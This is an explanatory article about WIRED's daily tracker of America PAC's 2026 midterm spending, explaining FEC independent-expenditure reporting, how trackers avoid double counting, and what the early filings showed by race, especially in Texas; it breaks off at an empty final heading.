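# WIRED's daily tracker of America PAC's spending on ads, mail and texts in the 2026 midterms

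## The tracker, America PAC and the kinds of money involved

In October 2026, WIRED magazine launched a web page tracking America PAC's daily spending on the United States midterm elections of 3 November. America PAC is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to federal candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, founded it in 2024 and has supplied most of its money. The midterms fall halfway through a president's term and decide every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

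This description of the page relies on a WIRED passage that Political Wire quoted on 7 October in *Tracker Reveals Elon Musk’s Midterm Spending* (2026). WIRED called the page a live tracker with daily updates. It showed where America PAC was putting its money, covering both individual races and Musk's overall influence on the election season. The data came from the group's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law and processes such filings daily. WIRED wrote that the filings list all the payments the group has made "for ads, mailers, and texts".

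Ads, mailers and texts are only part of what a group like America PAC pays for. In 2024 it also hired canvassers, rented halls and gave million-dollar prizes to voters, and Musk gave money to other groups as well. A few legal categories determine how much of this a tracker can pick up.

### America PAC from 2024 to 2026

The group began in May 2024, two months before Musk spoke of it in public. Chris Gober, a Republican campaign finance lawyer, filed its paperwork as treasurer, according to FactCheck.org's *America PAC* (2024). By the end of June the group had raised about $8.8 million, none of it from Musk. Early donors of $1 million or more included Antonio Gracias of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, Doug Leone of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital and the founder of the Jimmy John's sandwich chain.

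Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July, took credit for America PAC in an interview nine days later, and soon gave it far more than any other donor. His contributions had passed $118 million by mid-October. Filings from early December showed a total of $238 million, as Schouten, Wright and Leeds Matthews reported in *Musk spent more than a quarter-billion dollars to elect Trump*.

Most of the group's effort went into getting people who seldom or never voted to turn out for Trump. An FEC ruling in March 2024 made this help unusually valuable by letting super PACs coordinate door-to-door canvassing with the campaigns they backed. Until then, they had to plan their work without talking to those campaigns. The law caps what a donor may give to a campaign but not to a super PAC. The Trump campaign could therefore leave much of the canvassing to America PAC, using Musk's money, and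 save its own more limited funds for national advertising and outreach to Black and Latino men. James Blair, the campaign's political director, explained the arrangement in roughly those terms in *Elon Musk's America PAC spent about $200 million* (Merica, 2024). The $200 million figure came from an anonymous person familiar with the group's spending.

It is hard to say how many votes all this moved. Turnout for Trump rose in important rural areas of the battleground states, and Merica calls the door-knocking arguably the group's most effective work, but that account cannot separate the canvassers' effect from everything else in a presidential race. The Guardian found paid canvassers who claimed visits they had never made. WIRED, which covered America PAC well before it started the tracker, reported that some canvassers rode in the back of a rented van and faced threats over quotas they could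 not meet.

The group's sweepstakes, which paid $1 million to one voter each day, was better known than its canvassing. The group was taken to court over it, but a judge let it continue. Wright and Leeds-Matthews reviewed year-end filings in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* and reported that the giveaways cost more than $50 million.

On election night in 2024, Musk said America PAC would prepare for the midterms and also look at races for district attorney and judge. But on 20 May 2025 he told a Bloomberg forum in Doha by video that he would do "a lot less" political spending in the future, Ivanova (2025) reported in Fortune. Asked why, he said, "I think I've done enough."

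CBS News' *Elon Musk says he'll scale back political spending* reports that in the same exchange Musk said he would spend again if he saw a reason to, but did not currently see one. The interview came weeks after he had lost an expensive fight over a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Mesa (2026), in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*, treats the remark as a promise and says Musk did the opposite. The condition made the remark much weaker than a promise, though anyone who took it as a forecast of his spending would have been badly wrong.

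By July 2026, Reuters was reporting that America PAC expected to play a major part in Republican turnout through door knocking, digital advertising and direct mail, according to The Standard's *Musk super PAC wades into US midterms*. The group disclosed its first spending on the midterms in September, and WIRED's tracker followed within weeks. By mid-October, Musk had given America PAC $216 million for the cycle, according to Mesa's figures.

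### Where AI comes in

Musk also runs one of the larger AI developers. His company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged with SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. The tracker is therefore relevant to AI and politics because the biggest individual donor of the midterms had a large stake in how Washington treats AI.

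America PAC's connection to AI is fairly loose, because Musk did not set it up to influence AI policy. In 2024 he wrote that its key values were "supporting a meritocracy & individual freedom", and the ad that FactCheck.org describes from that autumn was about higher costs and illegal immigration. Other groups did organise around AI. One is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers in the technology industry want rapid AI development, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another is Public First Action, a nonprofit with money from the AI company Anthropic that favours stronger safeguards, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). WIRED's page showed how much Musk, who owned an AI company, was putting behind Republican candidates, but spending reports don't show what he wanted from them on AI, if anything.

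### The kinds of money

Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not limit contributions to groups making only "independent expenditures", a term explained below. USAFacts' *Super PAC definition* compares them with the older kind of political action committee. An ordinary PAC may give money directly to a candidate, but in the 2025–26 elections it could give at most $5,000 per election, and many PACs could give only $3,500. A super PAC may not give a candidate anything, whether in cash, in kind or as coordinated advertising.

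A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the exceptions as foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations. One man could not have put $238 million into America PAC without the 2010 ruling that allowed such contributions.

That $238 million consisted of contributions, meaning money that people give to a political group rather than money the group spends. On the last day of 2024, for instance, Musk gave America PAC about $11.2 million earmarked for "petition incentives", meaning the voter giveaways. FEC filings list contributions under the donor's name. Adding Musk's contributions to America PAC's advertising bills would count many of the same dollars twice.

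Independent expenditures are the important category for a tracker of ads and mailers. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines them as spending on messages that expressly advocate the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and are not made in cooperation with, or at the request or suggestion of, a candidate or a party. The definition covers direct mail and digital advertising as well as newspapers and television. A message can identify a candidate without naming them, using a phrase like "your Congressman."

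A message is express advocacy if it uses certain words, such as "Smith for Congress", or "defeat" beside a candidate's photograph. Without such words, it still counts if a reasonable person could read it only as a call to elect or defeat a candidate. The ad maker's intent is irrelevant.

America PAC's first disclosed spending of the 2026 elections, in August, was on printing to help Republican candidates for Congress. The largest share, more than $247,000, went to aid Ken Paxton, who was running for the Senate in Texas, according to ABC57's *Elon Musk’s super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms*. Committees itemise such payments on Schedule E of their regular reports, and often sooner in notices due within 24 or 48 hours.

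The condition about cooperation has its own test, based on who paid for the message, what was in it and how the payer dealt with the campaign. An ad can fail if the candidate's staff had a material say in its audience or timing. It can also fail if the group hires a supplier that worked for the candidate within the previous 120 days and that supplier passes on what it knows of the campaign's plans, although a written firewall inside the supplier's business is a defence. An ad that fails counts as an in-kind contribution to the candidate, which a super PAC may not make. The canvassing ruling of March 2024 allowed America PAC to plan its door-knocking with the Trump campaign, but it still had to keep its advertising independent of the campaign.

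Disbursements are the widest category. The FEC's *Making disbursements as a PAC* defines an expenditure as a payment made to influence a federal election, and a disbursement as any payment, including expenditures. A PAC must report all its disbursements. Some of America PAC's were not for ads. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found that the PAC spent $13,000 shortly before election night in 2024 to secure a catered space at the Four Seasons hotel in Philadelphia, and that it also paid for venues, event staff and police security.

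The difference between the categories can be large. America PAC had reported more than $137.7 million in independent expenditures by 28 October 2024, according to a count by the campaign finance website OpenSecrets, cited by FactCheck.org. About $65.5 million of that supported Trump and nearly $46.8 million opposed Kamala Harris. Two weeks later, the anonymous estimate of the group's whole effort for Trump was around $200 million. Because the two figures have different dates and sources, subtracting one from the other doesn't reliably measure the group's other spending, but neither figure should be used in place of the other.

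The same goes for super PACs as a class. USAFacts counts 2,526 of them in the 2023–24 cycle, which together took in $5.1 billion but spent only $2.7 billion on independent expenditures. Some of that gap is money moving between committees. *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion* (Massoglia, 2025) describes how Senate Majority PAC, the main super PAC aligned with Senate Democrats, provided initial funding for a new super PAC, WinSenate, which then bought the ads. When money is transferred this way, both committees report it as a receipt.

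Issue ads praise or criticise a politician or a policy without urging a vote. They fall outside the independent expenditure category, usually because of careful wording. For example, a video that tells viewers Senator Smith voted to raise their electricity bills and asks them to ring the senator's office is an issue ad. If its last line were "vote against Smith" instead, it would be an independent expenditure, though the effect on viewers would very likely be the same. Groups generally do not have to report issue ads to the FEC, although Massoglia notes an exception for television and radio ads close to an election.

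"Dark money" is election money whose original donors the public cannot see, usually because it has passed through a nonprofit. The term does not appear in federal campaign finance law, and people use it in slightly different ways. *Dark money definition*, from USAFacts, applies it to spending by groups that disclose what they spend on elections but not where the money came from. Massoglia also counts advertising that these groups never report to the FEC, which makes the total larger and less certain.

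A super PAC must name its donors, but its money can still be dark because a donor may be a nonprofit that does not have to name its own. In the 2024 elections, a nonprofit called Building America's Future, which Musk had reportedly helped to fund, gave more than $35 million to super PACs. The super PACs had to report the nonprofit as the source, but not who had funded it. The evidence for Musk's part in it therefore comes from press reports, while his contributions to America PAC are on the public record under his name.

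## How a payment for an ad reached the tracker

A super PAC's deadline for reporting an ad runs from the day the ad reaches the public, not the day the PAC orders or pays for it. The report then passes through the FEC's databases before most trackers pick it up. By then a single purchase may appear in the records three or four times, so a tracker needs rules for which entries to count.

### Ordering and running the ad

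Suppose a group wants online video ads supporting a Senate candidate. It signs a contract with a media firm, which makes the video and books the space, and it may pay some of the bill in advance. It does not yet have to file a quick report with the FEC, because the FEC's *§ 104.4* (2023), the regulation on how political committees report independent expenditures, counts the deadline from when the ad is "publicly distributed or otherwise publicly disseminated".

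If the group pays for an ad in one reporting period and the ad runs in the next, it first reports the payment as an operating expense on Schedule B, according to the FEC's instructions for the form (2016). Once the ad runs, the group reports it on Schedule E and enters the same amount as a negative on Schedule B, so that its total disbursements don't count the payment twice. If the group owes money for the ad but hasn't paid, it reports a debt on Schedule D instead. A tracker that uses only Schedule E will therefore usually miss next month's ads, even those the group has already paid for.

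### When the report falls due

Up to and including the 20th day before an election, the group must file a 48-hour report once its independent expenditures on the race reach $10,000, and another each time it spends a further $10,000. After the 20th day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the group has 24 hours to report. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a 48-hour report is due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the second day after the ad appears, and a 24-hour report is due by the same time on the day after it appears.

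The names are a little misleading because the deadlines fall at the end of a day. If an ad appears at 6 a.m. on a Monday, a 48-hour report is due almost 66 hours later, and a 24-hour report would be due almost 42 hours later.

For the general election of 3 November 2026, the 48-hour period ended on 14 October, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods*. The 24-hour period ran from 15 October to 1 November, according to *When Are the FEC Filing Deadlines?* by the software vendor ISPolitical. It ended then because the rule covers only ads that appear more than 24 hours before election day begins. An ad that first ran on 2 November needed no 24- or 48-hour report, and its cost could go in the post-election report, due by 3 December.

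WIRED's page was up by 7 October, about a week before the reporting rule changed. From 15 October, groups had to report small payments that could previously have waited, and they had to do it a day sooner. A burst of new entries in the second half of October could therefore come partly from the rule change. The effect on dollar totals was probably much smaller, since the lower threshold mostly adds small payments.

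Groups count towards the threshold separately for each race and each election. The FEC's *Aggregating independent expenditures* works through some cases:

- A group spends $6,000 supporting a Senate candidate in a primary and $4,000 opposing that candidate's rival. It has reached $10,000 and must file a 48-hour report.
- A group spends $5,000 on a Senate candidate and $5,000 on a House candidate. These are two races, so it need not file.
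- A group spends $5,000 on a candidate in the primary and $5,000 on the same candidate in the general election. These are two elections, so again it need not file.

Spending below the threshold goes into the group's next regular report. In principle, a group could spend $9,000 on each of 50 House races, $450,000 in all, without filing any 48-hour reports. Contracts, including enforceable oral ones, count toward the threshold just as payments do, so a group cannot stay under it by delaying payment.

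America PAC submitted its first filing on the midterms on the evening of 2 September. Martinez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Super PAC Dumped $800K Into Battleground Races in August* that it covered expenditures from 18 to 31 August and two more planned for 10 September. The dates can look odd at first, because a report on a large batch of mailers sent out on 18 August would have been due on 20 August. The most likely explanation is that the earlier dates are when America PAC ordered or paid for its printing, and that the material began to reach voters around 31 August, two days before the filing. The September entries show that a group may also report before it has to.

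### What one line contains

A 24-hour or 48-hour report consists mainly of Schedule E lines, one for each payment and candidate. The FEC's *48-hour reports* lists most of what the group must enter on each line, and the 2016 instructions add the category code.

| Field | What the group enters |
| --- | --- |
| Payee | Name and address of the person or firm receiving the money, if payments to it exceed $200 in total |
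| Purpose | A short description in the group's own words |
| Category code | A broad type of spending, such as 004 for advertising |
| Amount | The cost in dollars, or an estimate |
| Dissemination date | The day the ad or mailer reached the public |
| Payment date | The day the group paid, or a blank if it does not know |
| Candidate | Name, office, state and, for the House, district |
| Support or oppose | One or the other |
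| Election | Primary, general or special, with the year |
| Running total | Everything the group has spent on that race and election so far in the calendar year |

The group's treasurer must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that the spending was independent of the candidates and parties.

A filing can have many such lines, and some are for small amounts because the threshold applies to the total spent on a race. America PAC's first filing had 44 lines, the smallest for $500, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's America PAC enters the 2026 midterm elections*.

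A filer can't mark a single line on the form as both supporting one candidate and opposing another, so a group whose mailer does both has to divide the cost between two lines. In the Texas Senate race, America PAC's first filing listed about $123,000 supporting Ken Paxton and the same amount opposing James Talarico, his Democratic opponent. News reports that gave Paxton $247,000 of support had added the two lines together. The sum is a reasonable total for the race, but a tracker that shows support and opposition separately should show half as much under Paxton's name.

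The running total on each line also needs care, because it covers the whole race rather than that line alone. American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), a June filing by another political committee, has two lines naming Kevin Hern, a candidate in Oklahoma, one for $101,980.44 and the other for $118,636.11. Both lines give a running total of $220,616.55, which is the sum of the two amounts, so adding the running totals would give twice the true figure.

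When the FEC turns these lines into a data file, it adds record-keeping fields. Its *Independent expenditures file description* lists a filing number, an identifier for each transaction, a marker that separates new reports from amendments, and the number of any earlier filing that an amendment replaces. According to the description, the candidate's official ID number may be missing because the groups supply it themselves. A tracker that sorts races by that ID alone would miss the lines without one, so it needs to sort those by name, office, state and district.

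### How the data leaves the FEC

Most groups file electronically, and their reports appear on the FEC's website as soon as they file, according to the FEC's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. A reporter can read them there within minutes. A tracker that updates itself usually needs the same information in a form that a program can request, which the FEC provides through a free public service called OpenFEC.

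OpenFEC is an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request specific records and receive them as structured data. According to the FEC, anyone can sign up for a key that allows 1,000 requests an hour, with up to 100 records per request. That is plenty for following one committee, since all 44 lines of America PAC's first filing would fit in a single response.

The service offers the data in two forms. Raw electronic filings are available in real time, but they cover only the most recent four months and lack the coding that the FEC adds when it processes a report. Processed data goes back much further and is easier to search, but the FEC updates it only once a night. Using raw filings therefore makes a tracker more current but leaves its makers with more data cleaning to do.

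If an ad first ran on Monday 5 October 2026, the group could file its report as late as 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday. The raw filing would be public at once, but if that night's update had already started, the processed record would probably not appear until Thursday night's. OpenFEC may also keep serving an old stored answer for up to an hour after the update, according to the FEC's notes to its code. A tracker using processed data might therefore not show Monday's ad until Friday morning. From 15 October, the shorter deadline cut this delay by about a day.

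Processed records normally change only with the nightly update, so checking the database more often helps only if the program also reads the raw filings. Transformer, a publication about AI, runs a separate tracker of AI-industry PACs that collects new data every six hours, according to *About This Tracker*. In the passage Political Wire quoted, WIRED mentioned daily processing, which would fit a tracker built on the nightly data but does not rule out the use of raw filings as well.

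A tracker also has to choose which date to plot. The payment date and the date the ad appeared can differ, and the payment date is sometimes later. Follow the Crypto, a site that lists election spending by cryptocurrency groups, shows a $300,000 payment supporting Clay Fuller dated 7 April 2026 for an ad that had appeared on 6 April. If a tracker plots spending by the day an ad appeared, totals for the last few days will always look low at first and rise as reports arrive. Plotting by filing date avoids this, but a spike may only reflect the day the treasurer caught up on paperwork.

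### Musk Money Watch

*Musk Money Watch*, a site paid for by the advocacy group Guardrails Action, shows America PAC's spending race by race and publishes a fairly exact account of its method. The artwork makes the site's view of Musk fairly clear, but the figures come from the FEC, so anyone who distrusts them can run the same query. The site's method is not evidence of how WIRED built its own page.

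Each time someone opens the page, the tracker requests the Schedule E records of committee C00879510 from OpenFEC. America PAC (2026) put that number on its February report to the FEC. The tracker limits the request to 24-hour and 48-hour notices from the 2026 election cycle and keeps only the most recent version of each filing. It then adds raw electronic filings that FEC staff have not yet processed.

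These choices deal with most of the problems above. The raw filings close the overnight gap. Leaving out the regular reports avoids counting an ad twice when the group lists it again there. Using the latest version of each notice removes figures the group has since corrected. The same filing may appear in both the raw and processed data, so the program has to drop the raw copy once the processed one arrives.

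For each race, the site shows a figure called "cycle spending". It takes this figure from the running total on America PAC's most recent Schedule E line for that race, so it does not have to add up the individual payments. The running total covers one calendar year and one election rather than the whole cycle, so it would leave out money the group had spent on the same race in 2025 or in a primary earlier in 2026. This probably made little difference, because America PAC disclosed its first midterm spending only in September 2026.

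The shortcut also means that if America PAC's treasurer got a running total wrong, the site would repeat the mistake. Adding up the lines instead would avoid this.

Guardrails Action lists each race with the candidate America PAC supported there, under the heading "To elect". But the running total also includes spending against that candidate's opponents. So the Texas figure would appear in the same row as Paxton's name, although half of the Texas money in the first filing paid for material opposing Talarico.

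### Counting each dollar once

Most errors in a home-made total come from counting something twice, and there are two main ways to do it.

When a group amends a report to correct it, it files a new version, and the FEC keeps both. The FEC's guide to its independent expenditure file warns that lines from the original stay in the file, so totals will be too high unless the user removes the old lines. The FEC's *Version methodology* explains that, to help with this, the agency marks each line in a 24-hour or 48-hour report as belonging to a current, past or unknown version.

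A line can be marked "unknown" when a group means to amend a report but files the correction as a new report by mistake, or files a new report as an amendment. The FEC leaves users to judge such lines. OpenFEC's filter for the latest versions always lets unknown ones through, according to *fec_get_schedules_schedule_e*, jonthegeek's guide to using the service from the programming language R. A careful tracker would therefore need someone to check these lines by hand.

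Spending can also be double counted because a PAC must report each independent expenditure on Schedule E of its next regular report, even if it has already reported it in a 24-hour or 48-hour notice. In 2026 the pre-election report covered 1 to 14 October and was due on 22 October. The post-election report covered 15 October to 23 November. An ad from early October would therefore have appeared in the data twice before election day, and an ad from late October would have appeared a second time by early December.

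The FEC avoids this in its own totals for each candidate by leaving out the 24-hour and 48-hour notices, which also makes those totals slower to include new spending. In mid-October, they would have lacked much of the spending that a tracker built on notices already showed, so a mismatch between the two would not mean that either was wrong.

In an invented example, a group called Example PAC is active in one Senate race. On 1 October it runs digital ads supporting candidate A and reports a cost of $120,000. On 5 October it sends an $80,000 mailing that praises A on one side and attacks candidate B on the other, and it divides the cost equally between the two. A few days later the treasurer finds that the digital ads cost $150,000 and amends the first report. On 22 October the group files its regular report, which lists all of this spending again.

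| Filing | Line | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 48-hour report | Digital ads supporting A | $120,000 |
| Second 48-hour report | Mailing supporting A | $40,000 |
| Second 48-hour report | Mailing opposing B | $40,000 |
| Amendment to the first report | Digital ads supporting A | $150,000 |
| Regular report | Digital ads supporting A | $150,000 |
| Regular report | Mailing supporting A | $40,000 |
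| Regular report | Mailing opposing B | $40,000 |
| Sum of every line | | $580,000 |

Example PAC has spent $150,000 on digital ads and $80,000 on the mailing, for a total of $230,000. Adding every line gives $580,000, about two and a half times the actual total. Removing the original $120,000 lowers the sum to $460,000, and removing the regular report as well lowers it to $230,000.

Counting only the regular report and ignoring all the notices would also give $230,000, but not until 22 October, three weeks after the digital ads began, so a daily tracker would normally start from the notices.

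A program can also get the total in this example wrong in other ways. If the treasurer files the correction as a new report, a program may count both the $120,000 and the $150,000 and arrive at $350,000, even after leaving out the regular report. A program that removes duplicates by deleting any line with the same payee, date and amount as another will delete half of the mailing and arrive at $190,000. The FEC suggests comparing the targeted candidate as well, which would prevent this. The problem could arise in practice, since America PAC's first filing had such a pair of roughly equal lines in Texas.

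A site that uses running totals would face a different problem with Example PAC. Both of the mailing's lines would give a total of $200,000, the original $120,000 plus $80,000 for the mailing. If the treasurer corrected only the first report and the site took its figure from the mailing, the site would show $200,000 until the group reported something new in that race.

Estimates make matching harder still. According to the FEC's *Estimating independent expenditures*, a group that does not yet know what an ad cost may put an estimate in its notice and the actual figure in its next regular report. If the amounts differ, a program that looks for identical amounts will treat the two entries as separate ads. Ignoring regular reports avoids that mistake, but the program will then keep showing the estimate unless the group also amends its notice. Groups are supposed to label estimates in the purpose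 field, so a tracker could at least mark those amounts as provisional.

Some entries are hard to interpret even for a human reader. In August 2026, AFP Action's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) included a $175,000 line for "media placement" naming Joshua Turek, a candidate in Iowa. A note described it as a reallocation of placement that the group had first reported on 6 August. AFP Action may have been moving money it had already reported from one line to another. In that case, a program that added the $175,000 to its total would count it twice, unless the group had also entered a matching reduction.

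### Sorting ads from mailers and texts

FEC filings have no field that separates ads from mailers and texts. The category code does not help much, since code 004 covers advertising in general, including the cost of making the ads. Separate totals for each medium have to be worked out from the stated purpose of each payment, which each group writes in its own words.

The easiest way to sort payments is by keywords in their stated purpose. "Digital advertising" goes under online ads, "mailer" or "postage" under mail, and "text messages" or "SMS" under texts. This works well when groups describe their payments clearly. For example, Follow the Crypto's list for March 2026 includes a $3,400 payment by the super PAC Fairshake with "Text Messages (Estimate)" in its purpose.

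The American Mission report is harder to classify. The purpose of its $101,980.44 line is "MEDIA PLACEMENT / TEXT MESSAGES", which a program would count as either ads or texts, depending on whether it looks for "media" or "text" first. The line could also cover both, with no way of telling how much went to each. The purpose of the $118,636.11 line is "MEDIA PLACEMENT / MEDIA PRODUCTION", which doesn't identify the medium and combines the cost of making an ad with the cost of showing it. Counting the whole sum as air time or online space would overstate how much advertising voters saw.

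Some groups list the two costs separately. The super PAC Protect Progress reported $22,626 for a "Media Buy" against Juliana Stratton in March 2026, and $3,100 for "Media Production" on another line. But a tracker cannot apply that ratio to American Mission, because production is often a fixed cost, so its share depends heavily on how widely a group shows the ad.

Other descriptions are too short to sort. Fellowship PAC gave "Advertising" as the purpose of both the $300,000 payment supporting Clay Fuller and a $350,000 payment supporting Felix Moore. The payee's name may help if the firm handles only one medium. But both of American Mission's lines were for payments to the same company, Summit Ridge Media Group, so the name would not help tell them apart.

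A keyword list would very likely count America PAC's early payments for printing as mail. But canvassers also carry printed leaflets, so the word "printing" alone does not show whether the material was mailed or delivered by hand.

AFP Action's August report has a similar gap. It includes an $11,578.05 line for "mailer production" that names Dan Sullivan, a candidate in Alaska. The line is clearly for mail, but the description doesn't show whether the price included postage. If the group listed postage separately under a vaguer description, a tracker would miscategorize part of the mailing's cost.

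A tracker can reduce these errors by keeping a category for payments it cannot sort and showing the original wording next to each one. Leaving a $350,000 payment described only as "Advertising" in that category is more honest than assigning it to television or the internet, even if the category becomes large. Putting a payment under the wrong medium does not affect the total for a race, because the amount and the candidate have their own fields, so a tracker's figures for each race are generally more reliable than its figures for each medium.

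## What the filings showed about America PAC's spending

The passage that Political Wire quoted from WIRED's page described the tracker but gave no totals. The page drew on public filings, so news reports about the same filings are a fair guide to what its readers could have learned. The first filings, in early September, showed about $800,000 in printing. By late October, the filings showed tens of millions of dollars going into a single Senate race.

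### The first filings

America PAC's 2 September filing listed $800,475.74 in spending, the Washington Examiner reported. Almost 90% of the money went to seven Senate races, and 31% went to Texas alone. Most of the figures below come from Martinez. The figure for the four smaller Senate races is approximate because it was calculated by subtracting the others from the total.

| Race | Amount | Whom the spending was meant to help |
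| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas Senate | $247,595 | Ken Paxton (about half for him, half against James Talarico) |
| Maine Senate | $170,000 | Susan Collins |
| Ohio Senate | $105,000 | Jon Husted |
| Senate races in New Hampshire, Iowa, Alaska and Michigan | about $190,000 together | The Republican candidates |
| House races | nearly $90,000 together | Scott Perry, Rob Bresnahan, Tom Kean Jr., Mike Lawler and others |

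The Texas Tribune reported that every payment was listed as "printing," a term that typically covers mailers, signs and flyers. A tracker that sorted this filing by medium would have shown only one category.

The money went mainly to defending seats that Republicans already held. Collins and Husted were sitting senators, the four House candidates named in the table were all incumbents, and the Texas seat belonged to John Cornyn, a Republican whom Paxton had beaten in the primary. Democrats held the seat in only two of the Senate races, New Hampshire and Michigan.

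America PAC spent little on House races. In *Musk has started spending money to help Ken Paxton*, a CNN report, Schouten and Svitek counted 15 candidates who benefited from the first spending. If seven of them were running for the Senate, America PAC spent an average of about $11,000 on the races of each of the other eight. None of this money went to the candidates, although some reports described it as contributions to them. America PAC paid for the printing itself because super PACs are banned from giving to candidates.

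Schouten and Svitek put the first spending at about $840,000 and said it was disclosed on Thursday 3 September, a day later than other outlets reported. They may have included a small extra filing, or the payments planned for 10 September. The gap is only about 5%, and accurate reports can differ this much when a committee files several times in a week.

On Friday 4 September, America PAC disclosed another $2.9 million, nearly half of it for Texas. Its reported total had risen to about $3.7 million in two days, and the share going to Texas had passed 40%. The group's priorities were about the same as in its first filing, but the spending was much larger.

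Even $3.7 million was a small part of the spending people expected. The Standard cited a New York Times report that America PAC had a funding target of up to $120 million. Wheeler, writing for the conservative Daily Wire, expected Musk to spend $100 million to $200 million on the midterms. These figures described intentions, which a group does not have to report to the FEC, so a tracker built on spending notices could show only what America PAC had spent so far.

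### Texas from August to October

News reports give a better series of figures for the Texas race than for any other. Republicans don't usually need help in Texas, but Paxton's primary campaign against Cornyn had left them with an expensive seat to defend. Paxton had also been impeached in 2023 over allegations of bribery and corruption, though the state Senate acquitted him that year. In August, Democrats spent $13.3 million on advertising in the race and Republicans spent $4.7 million, according to figures Schouten and Svitek took from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political commercials.

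| When reported | America PAC's spending in the Texas Senate race | Medium, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 September | $247,595, split about equally between supporting Paxton and opposing Talarico | Printing |
| About 5 September | $1.4 million against Talarico | Digital media and printing |
| 11 September | Nearly $2.4 million for Paxton and against Talarico | Not given |
| Late October | More than $33 million for Paxton and $28 million against Talarico | Not given |

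The second figure comes from The Texas Tribune, the third comes from WBAP's *Musk-Backed PAC Adds $2.4M To Paxton Fight As GOP Spending Tops $12M* (2026), and the last is the Guardian's count. The Guardian's two amounts add up to about $61 million, roughly 25 times the 11 September total. To reach that in six or seven weeks, the group would have had to spend well over a million dollars a day on this one race.

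*Musk Spent Half a Billion and Lost* (2026), the Stochastic Parrot's machine-written comparison of news coverage from the day after the election, lists a lower figure of $45 million for America PAC in Texas, which it took from the Daily Signal. That figure may have been out of date, or it may have covered fewer kinds of spending. Both figures imply very rapid growth after mid-September, but the $16 million difference is too large to be rounding, so $61 million is best treated as one outlet's count rather than a settled total.

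The Stochastic Parrot found outlets giving even higher figures for Texas, of $158 million, $189 million and more than $200 million. Musk gave the $158 million to the main Senate Republican super PAC, as Birenbaum and Serrano (2026) reported in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*. A tracker limited to America PAC's spending would leave it out, and a reader who noticed the gap might wrongly conclude that the tracker was broken.

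The split between $33 million for Paxton and $28 million against Talarico may reflect how America PAC divided its bills more than how positive or negative its campaign was. On 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election, the group reported two payments of $40,000 to the same canvassing firm for the same kind of work, one naming Donald Trump and the other Kamala Harris. It had most likely taken a single $80,000 bill for door-knocking and divided it equally between supporting Trump and opposing Harris.

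If it did the same in Texas, the two sums were close largely because of bookkeeping. The first filing, with two matching amounts of about $123,000, fits that pattern. The Texas Tribune's figure of $1.4 million "against Talarico" a few days later fits less well, because the group had by then reported only about $1.6 million or $1.7 million for the whole race. Most of the second batch of Texas spending would then have opposed Talarico, unless the newspaper was using the phrase loosely for all spending in the race.

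### Media and vendors

America PAC was buying more than print by the first weekend of September. A few days later, it was running ads online and on streaming services against Democratic Senate candidates in four states, according to Axios' *Musk's PAC goes big on trans attack ads* (2026). Streaming ads are hard to classify as either digital or television advertising, because many people watch them on a television set but a group may well report the purchase as digital media.

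Other digital ads were about registering to vote. Schouten and Svitek describe one that told Facebook users in Texas "your state could flip control of the Senate" and encouraged them to check their registration. The ad did not urge a vote for anyone, so a total for the Texas race based on Schedule E would normally leave it out, even though it was plainly part of the same effort.

Door-knocking was probably a large part of the Texas operation. Someone who had spoken to the group told Schouten and Svitek that it was hiring for what that person believed would be an expansive turnout effort in the state. In *Elon Musk is spending almost $200 million to buy Ken Paxton*, Talarico (2026) wrote that Paxton had "functionally" handed America PAC his whole field and turnout operation. Talarico made this claim in a fundraising appeal against Paxton, his opponent, so it needs other evidence. The hiring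 provides some, and the arrangement would resemble the one America PAC had with the Trump campaign in 2024. Neither source gives the number of canvassers or what they cost, so the spending is hard to estimate.

The tracker's figures may still have included canvassing. America PAC listed the purpose of the $40,000 entries from 2024 as "canvassing/field operations", in the same kind of notice it used for ad payments. If it reported door-knocking this way again in 2026, its total for a race would have included canvassers' wages as well as mailers and video. It could therefore be wrong to describe the whole $61 million as advertising.

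Andrew Romeo, America PAC's spokesman, told CNN that the group was "working in full coordination with the entire GOP apparatus". This appears to conflict with the group's filings, in which a treasurer certifies that spending was independent of candidates and parties. The FEC's 2024 ruling on canvassing resolves some of the apparent conflict, since it let the group plan its door-knocking with campaigns. Romeo may also have meant only that everyone was working towards the same goal. His remark is not evidence that any particular ad broke the rules, but "independent" on a Schedule E line is the group's own description of its spending.

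The filings also list the firms that received the money. News coverage in September mostly reported sums and candidates, but two notices from the end of the 2024 campaign identify some of the recipients. One lists the $40,000 payments to Blitz Canvassing LLC of Denver. By then, America PAC had reported spending $152.7 million on that year's presidential race. The other, filed a few days earlier, lists payments to IMGE LLC, a Washington firm, for "texting" in two California House races, with $3,877.13 under David Valadao's name and $4,837.57 under Ken Calvert's.

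These examples suggest that America PAC's filings can be easier to sort by medium than those of groups that write only "advertising", because "texting" and "canvassing" each refer to one kind of work. The examples also show why total spending is a poor guide to how many voters a group contacted. A few thousand dollars can pay for many text messages but far fewer doorstep conversations. Neither notice shows which firms the group hired in 2026, and committees often change suppliers between elections.

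Chris Young, who directed America PAC's work in 2024 and is named on both notices, was heading Musk's political team again in 2026, according to Schouten and Svitek.

### What the ads said

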